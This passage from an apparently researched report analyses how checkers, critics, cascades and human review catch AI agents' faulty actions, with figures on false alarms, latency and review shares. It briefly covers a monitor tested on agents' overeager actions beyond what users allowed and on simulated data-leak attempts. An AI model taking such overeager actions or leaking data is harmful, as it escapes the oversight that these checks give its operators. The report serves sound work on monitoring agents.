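Althoubi's evidence on silent failure comes mainly from a test of 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first produced the correct final file, then expressed the edit in several formats and slightly changed the original file, for instance by adding a line near the top or altering the indentation. This imitates an agent editing a file that has changed since the agent read it. Because the correct file already existed, misplaced edits were easy to identify.

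| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Wrong, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, ignoring spaces and line breaks | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Quotes the surrounding lines (a "unified diff") | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The remaining edits failed cleanly. When edits identified the function to replace by name, 12.7% replaced a different function with the same name, even though the file hadn't changed. The software can check quoted code against the file, whereas a line number always points to some line, even if it's the wrong one. An operator can therefore prevent many silent failures by choosing a different edit format, without adding a separate checker.

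Approximate matching is riskier for edits with several separate parts, because each part quotes less code. It put 39% of these edits in the wrong place without reporting an error. Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

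Per 100 such edits, Robust-Apply gives up about 47 correct ones to prevent about two silent errors, or roughly 20 for each error. By the rule for setting thresholds, that is worthwhile only if a silent error is more than about 20 times as bad as a refused edit. This may well be true where the agent can reread the file and try again, since a refusal then does little harm. Approximate matching makes many more silent errors on edits with several parts, so refusing is much easier to justify there.

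### Ten steps in a row

In an illustrative example, an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The full checker catches 95.8% of wrong actions and flags 7% of correct ones. The exact checks catch half of the wrong actions and flag no correct ones.

| | No check | Exact checks | Full checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which no wrong action takes effect | 60% | 78% | 98% |
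| Runs with at least one flag | – | 22% | 70% |
| Share of flags that are false | – | 0% | 58% |
| Runs that finish correctly without a flag | 60% | 60% | 29% |

Without a check, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%. With the full checker, a wrong action gets through on 0.21% of steps, so about 98% of runs let none through if the agent carries on after each flag. But the checker flags 11.4% of steps, which interrupts 70% of runs. The chance that a step is both right and unflagged is 0.95 × 0.93, so 29% of ten-step runs finish correctly without interruption.

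If every flag ended the run, the agent would complete 30% of its runs, almost all of them correctly. But the checker would also have stopped about half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

The checker catches nearly every wrong step and rarely flags a correct one, but 58% of its flags are false because correct steps are 19 times as common as wrong ones here. In Althoubi's test, fewer than 2% of the flags were false at the same settings, because four out of five commands were invalid. An operator who reads only the test result would expect far fewer false alarms than a fairly reliable agent would trigger.

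A checker that wrongly flags 7% of correct steps has a 52% chance of raising a false alarm over ten correct steps. *E-valuator* (2025) therefore defines the false-alarm rate over a whole run, as the chance that a checker flags a run that would have succeeded. To keep that rate below 10%, a checker can flag no more than about 1% of correct steps in a ten-step task, and 0.2% in a fifty-step task.

### When errors cluster

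Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. Suppose the same number of wrong actions all fall in one run out of ten, with half of the steps in that run wrong. Then 90% of runs contain no error even without a check. The full checker raises the share of runs in which no wrong action takes effect to 98%, as before, but this is now a gain of only 8 percentage points, much smaller than before. It still interrupts about half of the runs without errors.

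False alarms can also cluster. If the option "--colour" is missing from a checker's list, the checker flags it every time, so an agent that often uses this option may get ten flags in one run and none in the next. The same total number of false alarms then affects fewer runs than if they were spread evenly, and the operator can stop them all by adding one option to the list.

### When the agent can repair a flagged step

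An agent loses far fewer runs if it can find another way to take a flagged step. Suppose that in the ten-step example it finds a correct replacement after 85% of flags, whether false or justified. About 82% of runs would then finish correctly without outside help, compared with 60% without the checker.

The break-even repair rate is 58%, the same as the share of flags that are false, because each false flag puts a correct step at risk and each successful repair produces a correct step. The checker therefore helps only if successful repairs outnumber false flags. An operator can estimate the repair rate and the share of false flags from a fairly small number of logged runs.

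In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent responds badly. They trained a small critic, a model that watches a run and predicts whether it will fail. On tasks outside its training set, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, much higher than those of the confidence signals in the question-answering studies. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and had it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

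With the undo method, MiniMax-M2.1's success on questions that require several lookups fell from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%. Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the loss to how the two agents react to interruptions. The critic was also less accurate on MiniMax's runs than on GLM's (0.90 compared with 0.97), but that hardly explains a drop of 26 percentage points.

They express the effect of a critic as

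change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the share of runs that fail without the critic, *r* is the share of those that its interventions rescue, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs that they ruin. The critic helps when *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the critic. Interventions rescued 12% of the failing runs and ruined 56% of the successful ones, so they raise the success rate only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time without them. Qwen-3-8B's failure rate was above that, so intervening should help, and on all 202 tasks the best setting raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. With the same interventions, an agent that already succeeds half the time would have succeeded much less often. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying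 a critic, which seems sensible given how poorly the AUROC predicted the outcome.

The kind of feedback may matter too. Their critic was trained on labels that marked every step in a run the same way, based on whether the whole run succeeded, so it can predict failure without identifying the faulty step. Althoubi's checker identifies the suspicious option, which gives the agent something specific to fix.

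Even when a check rightly rejects something, the agent needs an alternative. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with correct search results, misleading ones or none, and scored their answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the reference answer.

| Search results | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.8 | 44.8 | 39.1 |
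| None | 52.7 | 22.3 | 2.9 |
| Misleading | 2.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

All three models did worse with misleading results than with none, so a checker that discarded bad results would help. It could recover about 50 of the 63 points that GPT-4o lost to misleading results. It would recover almost nothing for Llama unless the agent could find better results, because Llama answered few questions correctly without them. One misleading result need not ruin a run, since Qwen recovered to 39.1 when only an early result was misleading and later searches worked.

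### Checking before trying again

When an action appears to fail, agents often repeat it. This is dangerous if the action succeeded and only the reply was lost. For example, an agent that repeats a payment could pay twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated such faults for an agent running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. The agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The simulation sometimes lost the reply after an action had taken effect, delayed when a change became visible, or carried out only part of a request. The researchers compared three ways of handling an unclear failure.

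| After an unclear failure, the agent | Successful runs | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| tries again without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| checks, but never tries again | about 80% | about 20% |
| checks, then tries again if the action seems not to have happened | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did best. A likely reason is that a check can raise a false alarm. If the welcome message has been sent but isn't visible yet, the check doesn't find it and the agent sends a second one. A false alarm from a pre-action check, by contrast, only blocks a correct action.

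In each row, the two percentages add up to about 100, which suggests that nearly all the failed runs had repeated an action. Hardly any seem to have failed because an action never happened, so the agent had little to gain from retrying. On a task where actions often fail outright, an agent that never retried would leave more work undone.

The lead over checking with retrying, 80% to 72%, is also weak evidence. Mansoor and colleagues ran each method 25 times per setting in their main experiment. With that many runs, or even twice as many, the gap is only two to four runs and could easily be chance. In the main experiment, checking with retrying succeeded every time on the same task at the same fault level. The researchers warn against comparing absolute rates between the two experiments, but such a large difference makes the ranking of the two checking methods uncertain. The advantage of checking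 over blind retrying is better supported. At the highest fault level, checking before retrying raised success from 64% to 100% and cut runs with duplicates from 72% to 20%.

The value of a check after an action also depends on the model. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, had tools report success when a task had failed, or failure when it had succeeded. Letting the agent check the actual state reduced wrong claims about the outcome by 35 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reduction was zero for GPT-5.6 Sol because it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid these errors. Wang chose the faults to trigger these problems, so the figures don't show how often the problems occur in ordinary use.

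A more cautious model can't resolve every unclear failure. If a timeout looks the same whether or not a payment went through, the agent can't tell which happened. It needs a way to look up the payment, or a tool that makes repeating it safe. Payment systems and other services often make repeats safe by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. In Wang's tests, tools with this kind of protection reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points on average across the three models. An operator who controls the tool can therefore avoid the choice between retrying and giving up.

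### False alarms from model-based checkers

Checks on grammar and file contents can't determine whether a refund follows company policy. Developers often use another language model to check this, and the measured false-alarm rates of these models vary greatly.

In *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), critics reviewed each action of a customer-service agent before it took effect. If the critic objected, the agent received its reasons and could revise the action. GPT-4.1, given instructions but no special training, flagged about two thirds of the correct actions (it flagged a correct action in 46.8% of all the cases it judged and passed one in 24.0%). The researchers also trained two small critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on labelled actions from earlier runs. These flagged about 18% and 15% of the correct actions and caught a similar share of the faulty ones.

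The agent completed fewer tasks with the untrained critics. Without a critic, it completed an average of 31.7% of tasks across four kinds of service, including retail and airlines. That average fell to 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as the critic, and to 24.1% and 17.9% with two large Qwen models. The critics objected to valid actions, which made the conversations longer and led the agent to make needless revisions.

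With one trained critic the agent completed 31.8% of tasks, and with the other 30.4%, about the same as without a critic. But the share it completed in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 15.9% with the first critic and 19.5% with the second. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 15% would interrupt about 80% of correct ten-step runs, so the agent must have completed many tasks despite false alarms. After feedback from the trained critics, it also corrected 82% to 88% of faulty actions.

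A developer can avoid the build-up of false alarms by checking only the finished run. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that accepts or rejects completed customer-service runs. In retail, it rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs and 16 of 92 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 17% for the whole run. Of the 130 retail runs it accepted, 54 were wrong. In the airline tasks, it rejected 25 of 41 wrong runs and 7 of 17 correct ones. A check after the run also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

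Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the lowest false-alarm rate. In its auto mode, a model checks the agent's tool calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's test results for a fast first filter and the complete check.

| | First filter | Complete check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
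| Made-up attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The complete check removed nearly all of the first filter's false alarms but missed more of the actions it should have stopped. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These tests covered actions that go beyond what the user allowed, such as deleting data, not invented options or facts, so a checker for hallucinated actions could have quite different rates.

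At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 harmless calls still has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Anthropic evidently considers this acceptable, since it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). If the agent keeps attempting a blocked action, the system eventually asks the user for permission (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*), so the user decides what happens when the agent can't get around a false alarm.

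## How much time and computation does checking add?

A fixed program can check an agent's action in a few milliseconds, while a second language model took between one and three seconds in recent measurements. If the agent waits for each result, model checks add a minute or two to a 40-step task. The agent can avoid most of this delay by working while the check runs, but it still has to wait for the result before taking an action that can't be undone. Operators can also reduce computation by screening every step with a light check and sending only the doubtful ones to a more intensive check, though this lets some extra errors through.

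### What one check adds

Althoubi's shell checker takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. The first time a command uses a program, the checker builds a list of the program's options, which takes less than 2.85 seconds in 95% of cases.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a second model that reviews each tool call and decides whether to run it, ask the user or refuse. Over 277 steps, the agent, running on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, and the review added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. Llama Guard 3, a small safety model, took 0.15 seconds, but it writes only "safe" or "unsafe", about 3 tokens (word fragments), while the slower reviewer writes about 78, including a reason. That saving may disappear if a person then has to work out why a step was unsafe. Both models look for unsafe actions rather than invented ones, but a similar check for hallucinations should take about as long because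 the delay depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of text.

In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model judge takes 1.2 seconds per action. *PowerLens* (2026), an agent that manages a phone's battery, makes four model calls in sequence for each decision, which together take 12.2 seconds and cost $0.0050. The call that verifies the plan accounts for 2.4 seconds and $0.0009 of that.

About four fifths of that $0.0009 pays for reading the input, so a check costs more as the agent's history grows. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that agents operating a computer get slower as a task goes on because each prompt contains all the earlier steps. A checker that reads the same history slows down too. If every step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total amount the checker reads.

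Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how much checking adds to whole customer-service tasks. They added a planner and a verifier to a simple agent, so each turn needed at least three model calls instead of one, and each rejected action led to another attempt and another check. The expanded agent used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simple one. Part of the increase comes from the planner, so the verifier alone would add less.

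Comparing several samples for agreement takes more computation but not necessarily more time. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that token use grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the gain in accuracy shrinks on modern models. But if the samples run in parallel, the agent waits only for the slowest one. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (2026) reports that four parallel samples and a call to merge them raised token use by a factor of only 1.29 for one model. This figure doesn't isolate how many tokens sampling adds, because the method also gives the model knowledge from earlier tasks, which the baseline lacks.

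Repeated sampling can still make better use of computation than having a model criticise its own work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared the two methods on small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Sampling performed better when both methods generated the same number of tokens, including critiques the user never sees.

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which tested self-criticism, voting, debate and other checks, reports the highest figures. A single check multiplied the time for one output by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. The model being checked was small and cheap, with 8 billion parameters, while one of the critics had 70 billion. The same critic would increase the cost of an expensive agent by a much smaller factor.

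Measured delays for checks that search for evidence are hard to find, but *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for verifying citations, gives some idea of the cost. A model call costs about a hundred times as much per citation as a rule-based tool, and agentic versions cost another two to five times as much without matching gains. A checker that writes a search query and then reads the results makes at least two model calls, which take about three seconds at 1.2 to 1.6 seconds each, not counting the search itself.

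### Waiting for the verdict or working ahead

A three-second check on each of 40 steps adds two minutes if the agent waits every time. The table shows the same calculation for the measured checks. The measurements come from different tasks and hardware, so only the large differences mean much.

| Check | Time per check | 40 checks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program (Althoubi) | 0.003 s | 0.1 s |
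| Safety model, bare verdict (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 0.15 s | 6 s |
| Model judge (*Agent-Sentry*) | 1.2 s | 48 s |
| Model that gives a reason (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1.57 s | 63 s |
| Verification call (*PowerLens*) | 2.4 s | 96 s |

Ro and colleagues avoid much of the wait by starting the next steps before the check finishes. If the check changes the result, the software discards the work based on the original and resumes from the corrected output.

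If the agent needs 3.75 seconds for a step and the check takes three, each check finishes before the next step is ready. If all the checks pass, the agent waits only after the last step, and the delay falls from two minutes to three seconds. A rejection still arrives after three seconds, but the software has to throw away the step that the agent had begun.

Ro and colleagues estimate the wasted computation as

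expected waste = (1 − *m*) × cost of the steps started early, including their checks

where *m* is the share of outputs that the check leaves unchanged. For instructions, code and mathematics, *m* was commonly 0.6 to 0.8 or higher, so the software would discard at most about 40% of the work it started early. For tool calls, *m* fell to between 0.10 and 0.13 with some checks, which would waste nearly all of it. The waste is smaller where a check changes only the wording, since a quick text comparison can show that the later steps are still usable. That comparison didn't work for code or mathematics, so there the software always starts again from the corrected step.

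On three benchmarks, working ahead reduced the average time to a fully verified result by 22%, 31% and 49%. The paper's larger reductions, 51% to 63%, are for the time until the last step finishes, when some checks may still be running.

All of these tasks produce text, calculations or code that the software can discard. It can also discard a search result or an edit to a copy of a file. It can't take back a payment or an email, so the agent has to wait for the verdict before sending one. It also has to wait for any outstanding verdicts on earlier steps, because the payment or email may depend on them. If each check takes three seconds and three of the 40 actions are irreversible, including the last, the agent waits nine seconds in total. If a check takes 2.55 milliseconds, the agent has no reason to work ahead.

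Operators can also check fewer steps. Ro and colleagues planted errors at different points in more than 100 workflows. Errors in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first, while later steps often corrected errors in the middle. When only some steps can be checked, they prioritize the last step, then the first, then those that combine several earlier results. This order suits tasks that end in an answer, but an agent that sends money halfway through a task needs a check at that point.

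### When a cheap screen saves money

In a cascade, a cheap screen looks at every case, passes most of them and sends the rest to an expensive check. Let *F* be the cost of the full check, *s* the cost of the screen and *p* the share of cases that the screen passes. Every case incurs the cost of the screen, and a share of 1 − *p* also incurs the cost of the full check, so the average cost is

*s* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

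A screen that lets some cases skip the full check saves computation only if it uses less computation per case than the full check multiplied by the share of cases that skip it. If the screen uses a tenth as much computation as the full check and sends on 25% of cases, the total is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 of the computation needed to check everything fully. The same screen would save nothing if only 10% of cases skipped the full check.

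The same formula applies to time. In *Agent-Sentry*, fixed checks take under 10 milliseconds per run and leave 3.1% of actions to the model judge. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.40 seconds if the judge reviews every action.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade on finished answers rather than agent steps. JEV is a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label but writes no text. It takes a median of 0.15 seconds and costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes 1.89 seconds and costs $12.18. In a live test, JEV compared 510 pairs of answers, and GPT-6 Astra decided the pairs where JEV's confidence was below 0.9.

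JEV passed 46.5% of the pairs on to GPT-6 Astra, so the formula predicts about 47% of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra alone. The actual figure was 57%, because JEV passed on a larger share of the pairs from the harder of the two benchmarks, and those pairs were longer. The formula assumes that the cases passed on cost no more than the others, which will often be wrong.

The median time per check fell from 2.10 to 0.27 seconds, but this overstates the time saved by an agent that makes many checks. Pairs that JEV settled took 0.18 seconds, while those it sent on took 2.50 because they waited for both judges. With the same mix, 40 checks in sequence would take about 50 seconds, compared with 84 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Multiplying the median by 40 gives only 11 seconds.

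### The errors a screen lets through

If the screen passes a wrong step, the full check is never run on it. The screen also passes many correct steps, which reduces false alarms from the full check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong. The full check uses as much computation as a GPT-6 Astra judgment, catches 90% of the wrong steps it is run on and flags 10% of the correct ones. The screen uses a tenth as much computation and sends 250 steps to the full check, including 40 of the wrong ones.

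| Per 1,000 steps | Full check on every step | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $12 | $4 |
| Wrong steps let through | 5 | 14 |
| Correct steps flagged | 95 | 21 |

Suppose, as in the refund example, that a clerk settles each flagged step correctly for $5 and each error that gets through costs $50. The total is about $960 with the full check on every step and $990 with the cascade. The cascade saves $8 on computing, which is small compared with the cost of errors and reviews. It would be clearly worse than the full check if an error cost $100, and clearly better if an error cost $20.

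The example assumes that the full check would have caught 90% of the errors that the screen missed. It may catch far fewer if both tend to fail on the same cases. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%, so sending these items to Astra would not have improved accuracy on average. The screen is less reliable when the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. At the same confidence, JEV's error rate was 7.9% on such pairs and 1.5% on pairs where the right answer was more elaborate.

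Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, used JEV to screen work in tasks shared by several agents. The screen caught 91% to 95% of the cases in which they had planted errors. The cascade used 15% to 22% fewer language-model tokens than having a language model judge the work directly. This saving is much smaller than the 65% in the example of a screen at a tenth of the cost, but the agents' own work also uses tokens. In three existing systems, reviewing work and choosing the next agent together accounted for 32% to 44% of tokens, which limits how many tokens a screen can save.

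### How many labelled cases a threshold needs

The operator has to choose how confident the screen must be to settle a case by itself. Li and colleagues choose this threshold by running both judges on cases with known answers and simulating the cascade at several thresholds. They pick the one that sends the fewest cases to the second judge while keeping the cascade at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

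A simple rule accepts any threshold whose measured loss is within the two-point limit. A more careful rule first adds a margin of 1.645 standard errors to the loss to allow for sampling error. On one set of 100 labelled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which met the simple rule. With the margin, the loss could have been 4.3 points, so the careful rule chose 0.95. On 400 further pairs, 0.9 would have lost only a quarter of a point and sent 59% of the pairs to a full check, compared with 68% at 0.95. The careful rule led to more full checks than necessary because the margin was based on few labels.

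To measure how much additional labels help, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of labelled pairs for each combination of rule and number of labels. Risk in the table is the share of draws in which the cascade's accuracy on the remaining pairs was more than two points below GPT-6 Astra's.

| Rule | Labelled cases | Median share sent on | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 96 | 6% | 44.0% |
| Simple | 384 | 5% | 50.0% |
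| Careful | 96 | 32% | 5.2% |
| Careful | 384 | 13% | 2.9% |
| Careful, a threshold for each benchmark | 96 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Careful, a threshold for each benchmark | 384 | 17% | 0.1% |

With the careful rule, increasing the number of labels from 96 to 384 reduces both the share sent on and the risk, because four times as many labels halve the margin. More labels don't help the simple rule, which tends to choose a threshold right at the limit. Using a separate threshold for each benchmark reduces the risk even more, since about four fifths of the pairs came from the easier benchmark and could hide losses on the harder one. All the draws came from the same 1,850 pairs, so the risk could be higher when an operator's cases change over time.

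Having the clerk label 288 more cases at $5 each would also cost $1,440. If a full check costs about one cent, the savings from running fewer of them would take more than half a million cases to cover that cost. If the doubtful cases went to the clerk instead of a model, and the share sent on fell by the same 19 percentage points, the labels would pay for themselves after about 1,500 cases.

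## How much human review does a reliability target require?

The amount of human review a target requires depends on how often the agent is right on its own, how well its confidence separates right work from wrong, and how often reviewers reach the right result. In a test of 16 agent systems on clinical audits, 14 sent between 21% and 68% of their cases to people under a reliability target of 76%. In three of those 14, the agent had already been right on more than half of the cases it sent for review.

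### Where people step in

In the simplest design, the agent finishes a case before anyone looks at it. Software then accepts the result or passes it to a person, usually based on a confidence signal. This design works for a clinical audit, whose verdict has no effect until someone uses it, but not for a refund that the agent has already paid before the review.

In mid-run review, the agent pauses so that a person can approve, correct or reject the next step, or take over. Designers can make the pauses depend on confidence or fix them in advance. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for geographic data that stops at nine set points, for example before it replaces missing data with synthetic data. The researcher intervened about a dozen times in a project that measured the height of ground floors in a coastal town, and seven times in a project on crime rates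 in Atlanta. Such pauses help only if the person notices the problem. In the coastal project, the agent relied on an incomplete map of buildings and missed about 80 usable images, which distorted all the later statistics.

A review can also be advisory or blocking. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an action can still run after an advisory review records a rejection. An effective gate connects the reviewer's decision to the software that carries out the action, so that a rejection stops it. An operator can check which kind of review a system has by rejecting a harmless test action and seeing whether it still runs.

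Many systems have two tiers, proceed and halt. A third tier between them lets the agent proceed but flags the action for review afterwards. Take the earlier costs of $5 for a review and $50 for a wrong refund, and suppose that a wrong refund costs only $10 if a reviewer later reverses it and that making a customer wait costs $3. If *p* is the chance that the agent is right and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the average costs are:

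- proceed: (1 − *p*) × $50
- proceed but flag: $5 + (1 − *p*) × $10
- halt until someone has reviewed it: $5 + $3

The agent should proceed when *p* is above 87.5%, flag the refund when *p* is between 70% and 87.5%, and halt when *p* is below 70%. If nobody can reverse the refund, a flag costs $5 and saves nothing, so the agent should only proceed or halt.

A check with many false alarms is more useful for flagging activity for review than for stopping an agent. *CT0* (2026) tests a cybersecurity model on 236 records of agent activity. In a two-stage version, a fast check passed 9% of records to a slower one. Together they caught 103 of 125 risky records but also flagged 35 of 111 safe ones. The slower check alone caught 91 risky records and flagged 20 safe ones. *CT0* recommends the two-stage version for requesting review, but not for interrupting a live agent.

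### Why review in mid-run is harder to evaluate

To evaluate review at the end of a case, researchers can run the agent once on every case and save the results. The threshold affects only which results go to human reviewers, so researchers can test any number of thresholds on the same saved runs.

Reviewing an agent's work mid-run changes what the agent does next. In the ground-floor project, the agent asked for a key to an outside source of elevation data. The researcher refused and told it to use the elevation stored with each image. The later measurements depended on that decision, and researchers can't tell from a saved run what the agent would have done with the key. They therefore have to rerun the agent for each version of the review rule, with a real or simulated reviewer. For a system with 25 thresholds and 750 cases, this means 18,750 runs instead of 750.

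The result also depends on how the agent reacts to an interruption, as in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. Chatrath and colleagues' framework allows for mid-run review, but they have tested only review at the end of a case, so their figures don't apply to agents that people interrupt.

### From a target to a share of cases

When review comes at the end, the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

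*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is coverage, *a* is the share of accepted cases that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review. In the refund example, the agent decides 70 requests and gets 65 right. If the clerk gets 90% of the other 30 right, the total is 65 + 27 = 92 out of 100.

The share of cases sent to people is 1 − *c*. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calls this share the escalation ratio. It also reports the number of escalations, which an operator needs to plan staffing.

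Suppose an agent is right on 75% of cases, its reviewers are right on 90%, and the target is 85%. The table shows how much review is needed to reach the target if the confidence scores for right and wrong cases follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the confidence signal | Cases sent to people | Reviewed cases that were already right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 70% |
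| 0.7 | 32% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 15% |

Even a useless signal can meet the target, because reviewers are right more often than the agent, so sending them more cases raises average accuracy. A better signal reduces both the number of reviews and the share spent on answers that were already right. At an AUROC of 0.6, people review about half of the cases, and the agent was right on most of those.

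### Sixteen agents and 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, measured these quantities on real agent systems. Each of the 750 cases paired a patient's record with an audit question. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, the agent has to find the time of the scan, determine the patient's normal creatinine level (a measure of kidney function), check whether the patient was already on dialysis, and apply the clinical definition. It then states its confidence and gives a verdict of yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. An "indeterminate" verdict can be correct, so it doesn't count as an escalation.

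The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the confidence threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while keeping the combined reliability at least five percentage points above the target, assuming reviewers were right 90% of the time. They then applied the same threshold to the second half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the second half was at or above the target.

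The table shows seven of the 16 systems at a target of 76%. The first two columns of figures come from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half.

| System | Right without review | AUROC | Cases sent to people | Reliability with review | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
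| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |

Across all 16 systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. The best only matched the simulated signal that lost about half of the correct answers in the question-answering example. AUROC was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.12. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest AUROC but one of the lowest accuracies. Sixteen systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but an operator can't infer the quality of an agent's confidence from its benchmark score.

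Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on the first half, yet GPT-5.4 sent about a third more cases to people. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4's weaker confidence signal. They chose the pair because the accuracies were close and the confidence signals differed, so the gap is not typical of pairs in general. The gap also varies with the target. At a 71% target, Claude Sonnet 5 sent 12.0% of cases to people and GPT-5.4 sent 12.5%, and GPT-5.4 failed to qualify. At 80%, they sent 41.6% and 59.2%, respectively.

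The accuracies were close only on the first half. On the second half, the published results for each type of verdict imply that Sonnet 5 was right on 75% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 69%. That gap helps explain why Sonnet 5 ended up more reliable with less review, although it didn't affect how many cases each system sent to people, because the thresholds were already fixed.

A better confidence signal doesn't always mean less review at a particular target. Qwen and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the higher AUROC, but it sent almost twice as many cases to people. No threshold on Qwen's stated confidence came close to the target, so it needed a much stricter one, which exceeded the target by 11 points. At a target of 80%, the two systems sent nearly the same share, 62% and 61%.

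### Coarse scores, small samples and a ceiling

Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only by sending every case to people. It used five confidence values, and about two thirds of its cases on the second half shared the highest one. The strictest rule short of full review was therefore to send people every case below that value, about a third of the total. On the first half, that rule fell short of the required 81% (the target plus five points), which left only full review.

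On the second half, the rule that sent a third of cases to human review would have given a reliability of 83.8%, with a lower bound of 80.8%, enough to meet the 76% target. Using this result to choose the rule would have defeated the purpose of a held-out test, but it suggests that the 100% figure is due more to the coarse scores and the safety margin than to a lack of usable information.

GLM-5.2 needed the least review and was the only system that failed. Its reliability on the second half was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Reviewers saw only 41 of the 375 cases, and even if they had decided all 41 correctly, the lower bound would have been about 74%, still below the target. The published results imply that GLM-5.2's own accuracy fell from 75.7% on the first half to about 71% on the second. A drop that size can easily arise by chance with 375 cases, and reviewing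 so few of them gives little protection against it.

At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to people. The five-point margin raises the requirement on the first half to 90%, which is also the accuracy the researchers assume for reviewers. A mix of accepted and reviewed cases can therefore reach 90% only if at least 90% of the accepted verdicts are right. Under that condition, a system could accept at most a small number of its most confident verdicts.

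The steep rise near 85% is therefore partly due to the method. Without a margin, and with hindsight, Sonnet 5 could have reached 85% on the second half by sending 29.6% of cases to people, Opus 5 by sending 37.9% and GPT-5.4 by sending 59.2%. These figures are too low for planning because an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the new cases. Across all systems and targets, 95% of the thresholds the researchers chose with the margin qualified, but only 46% did without it.

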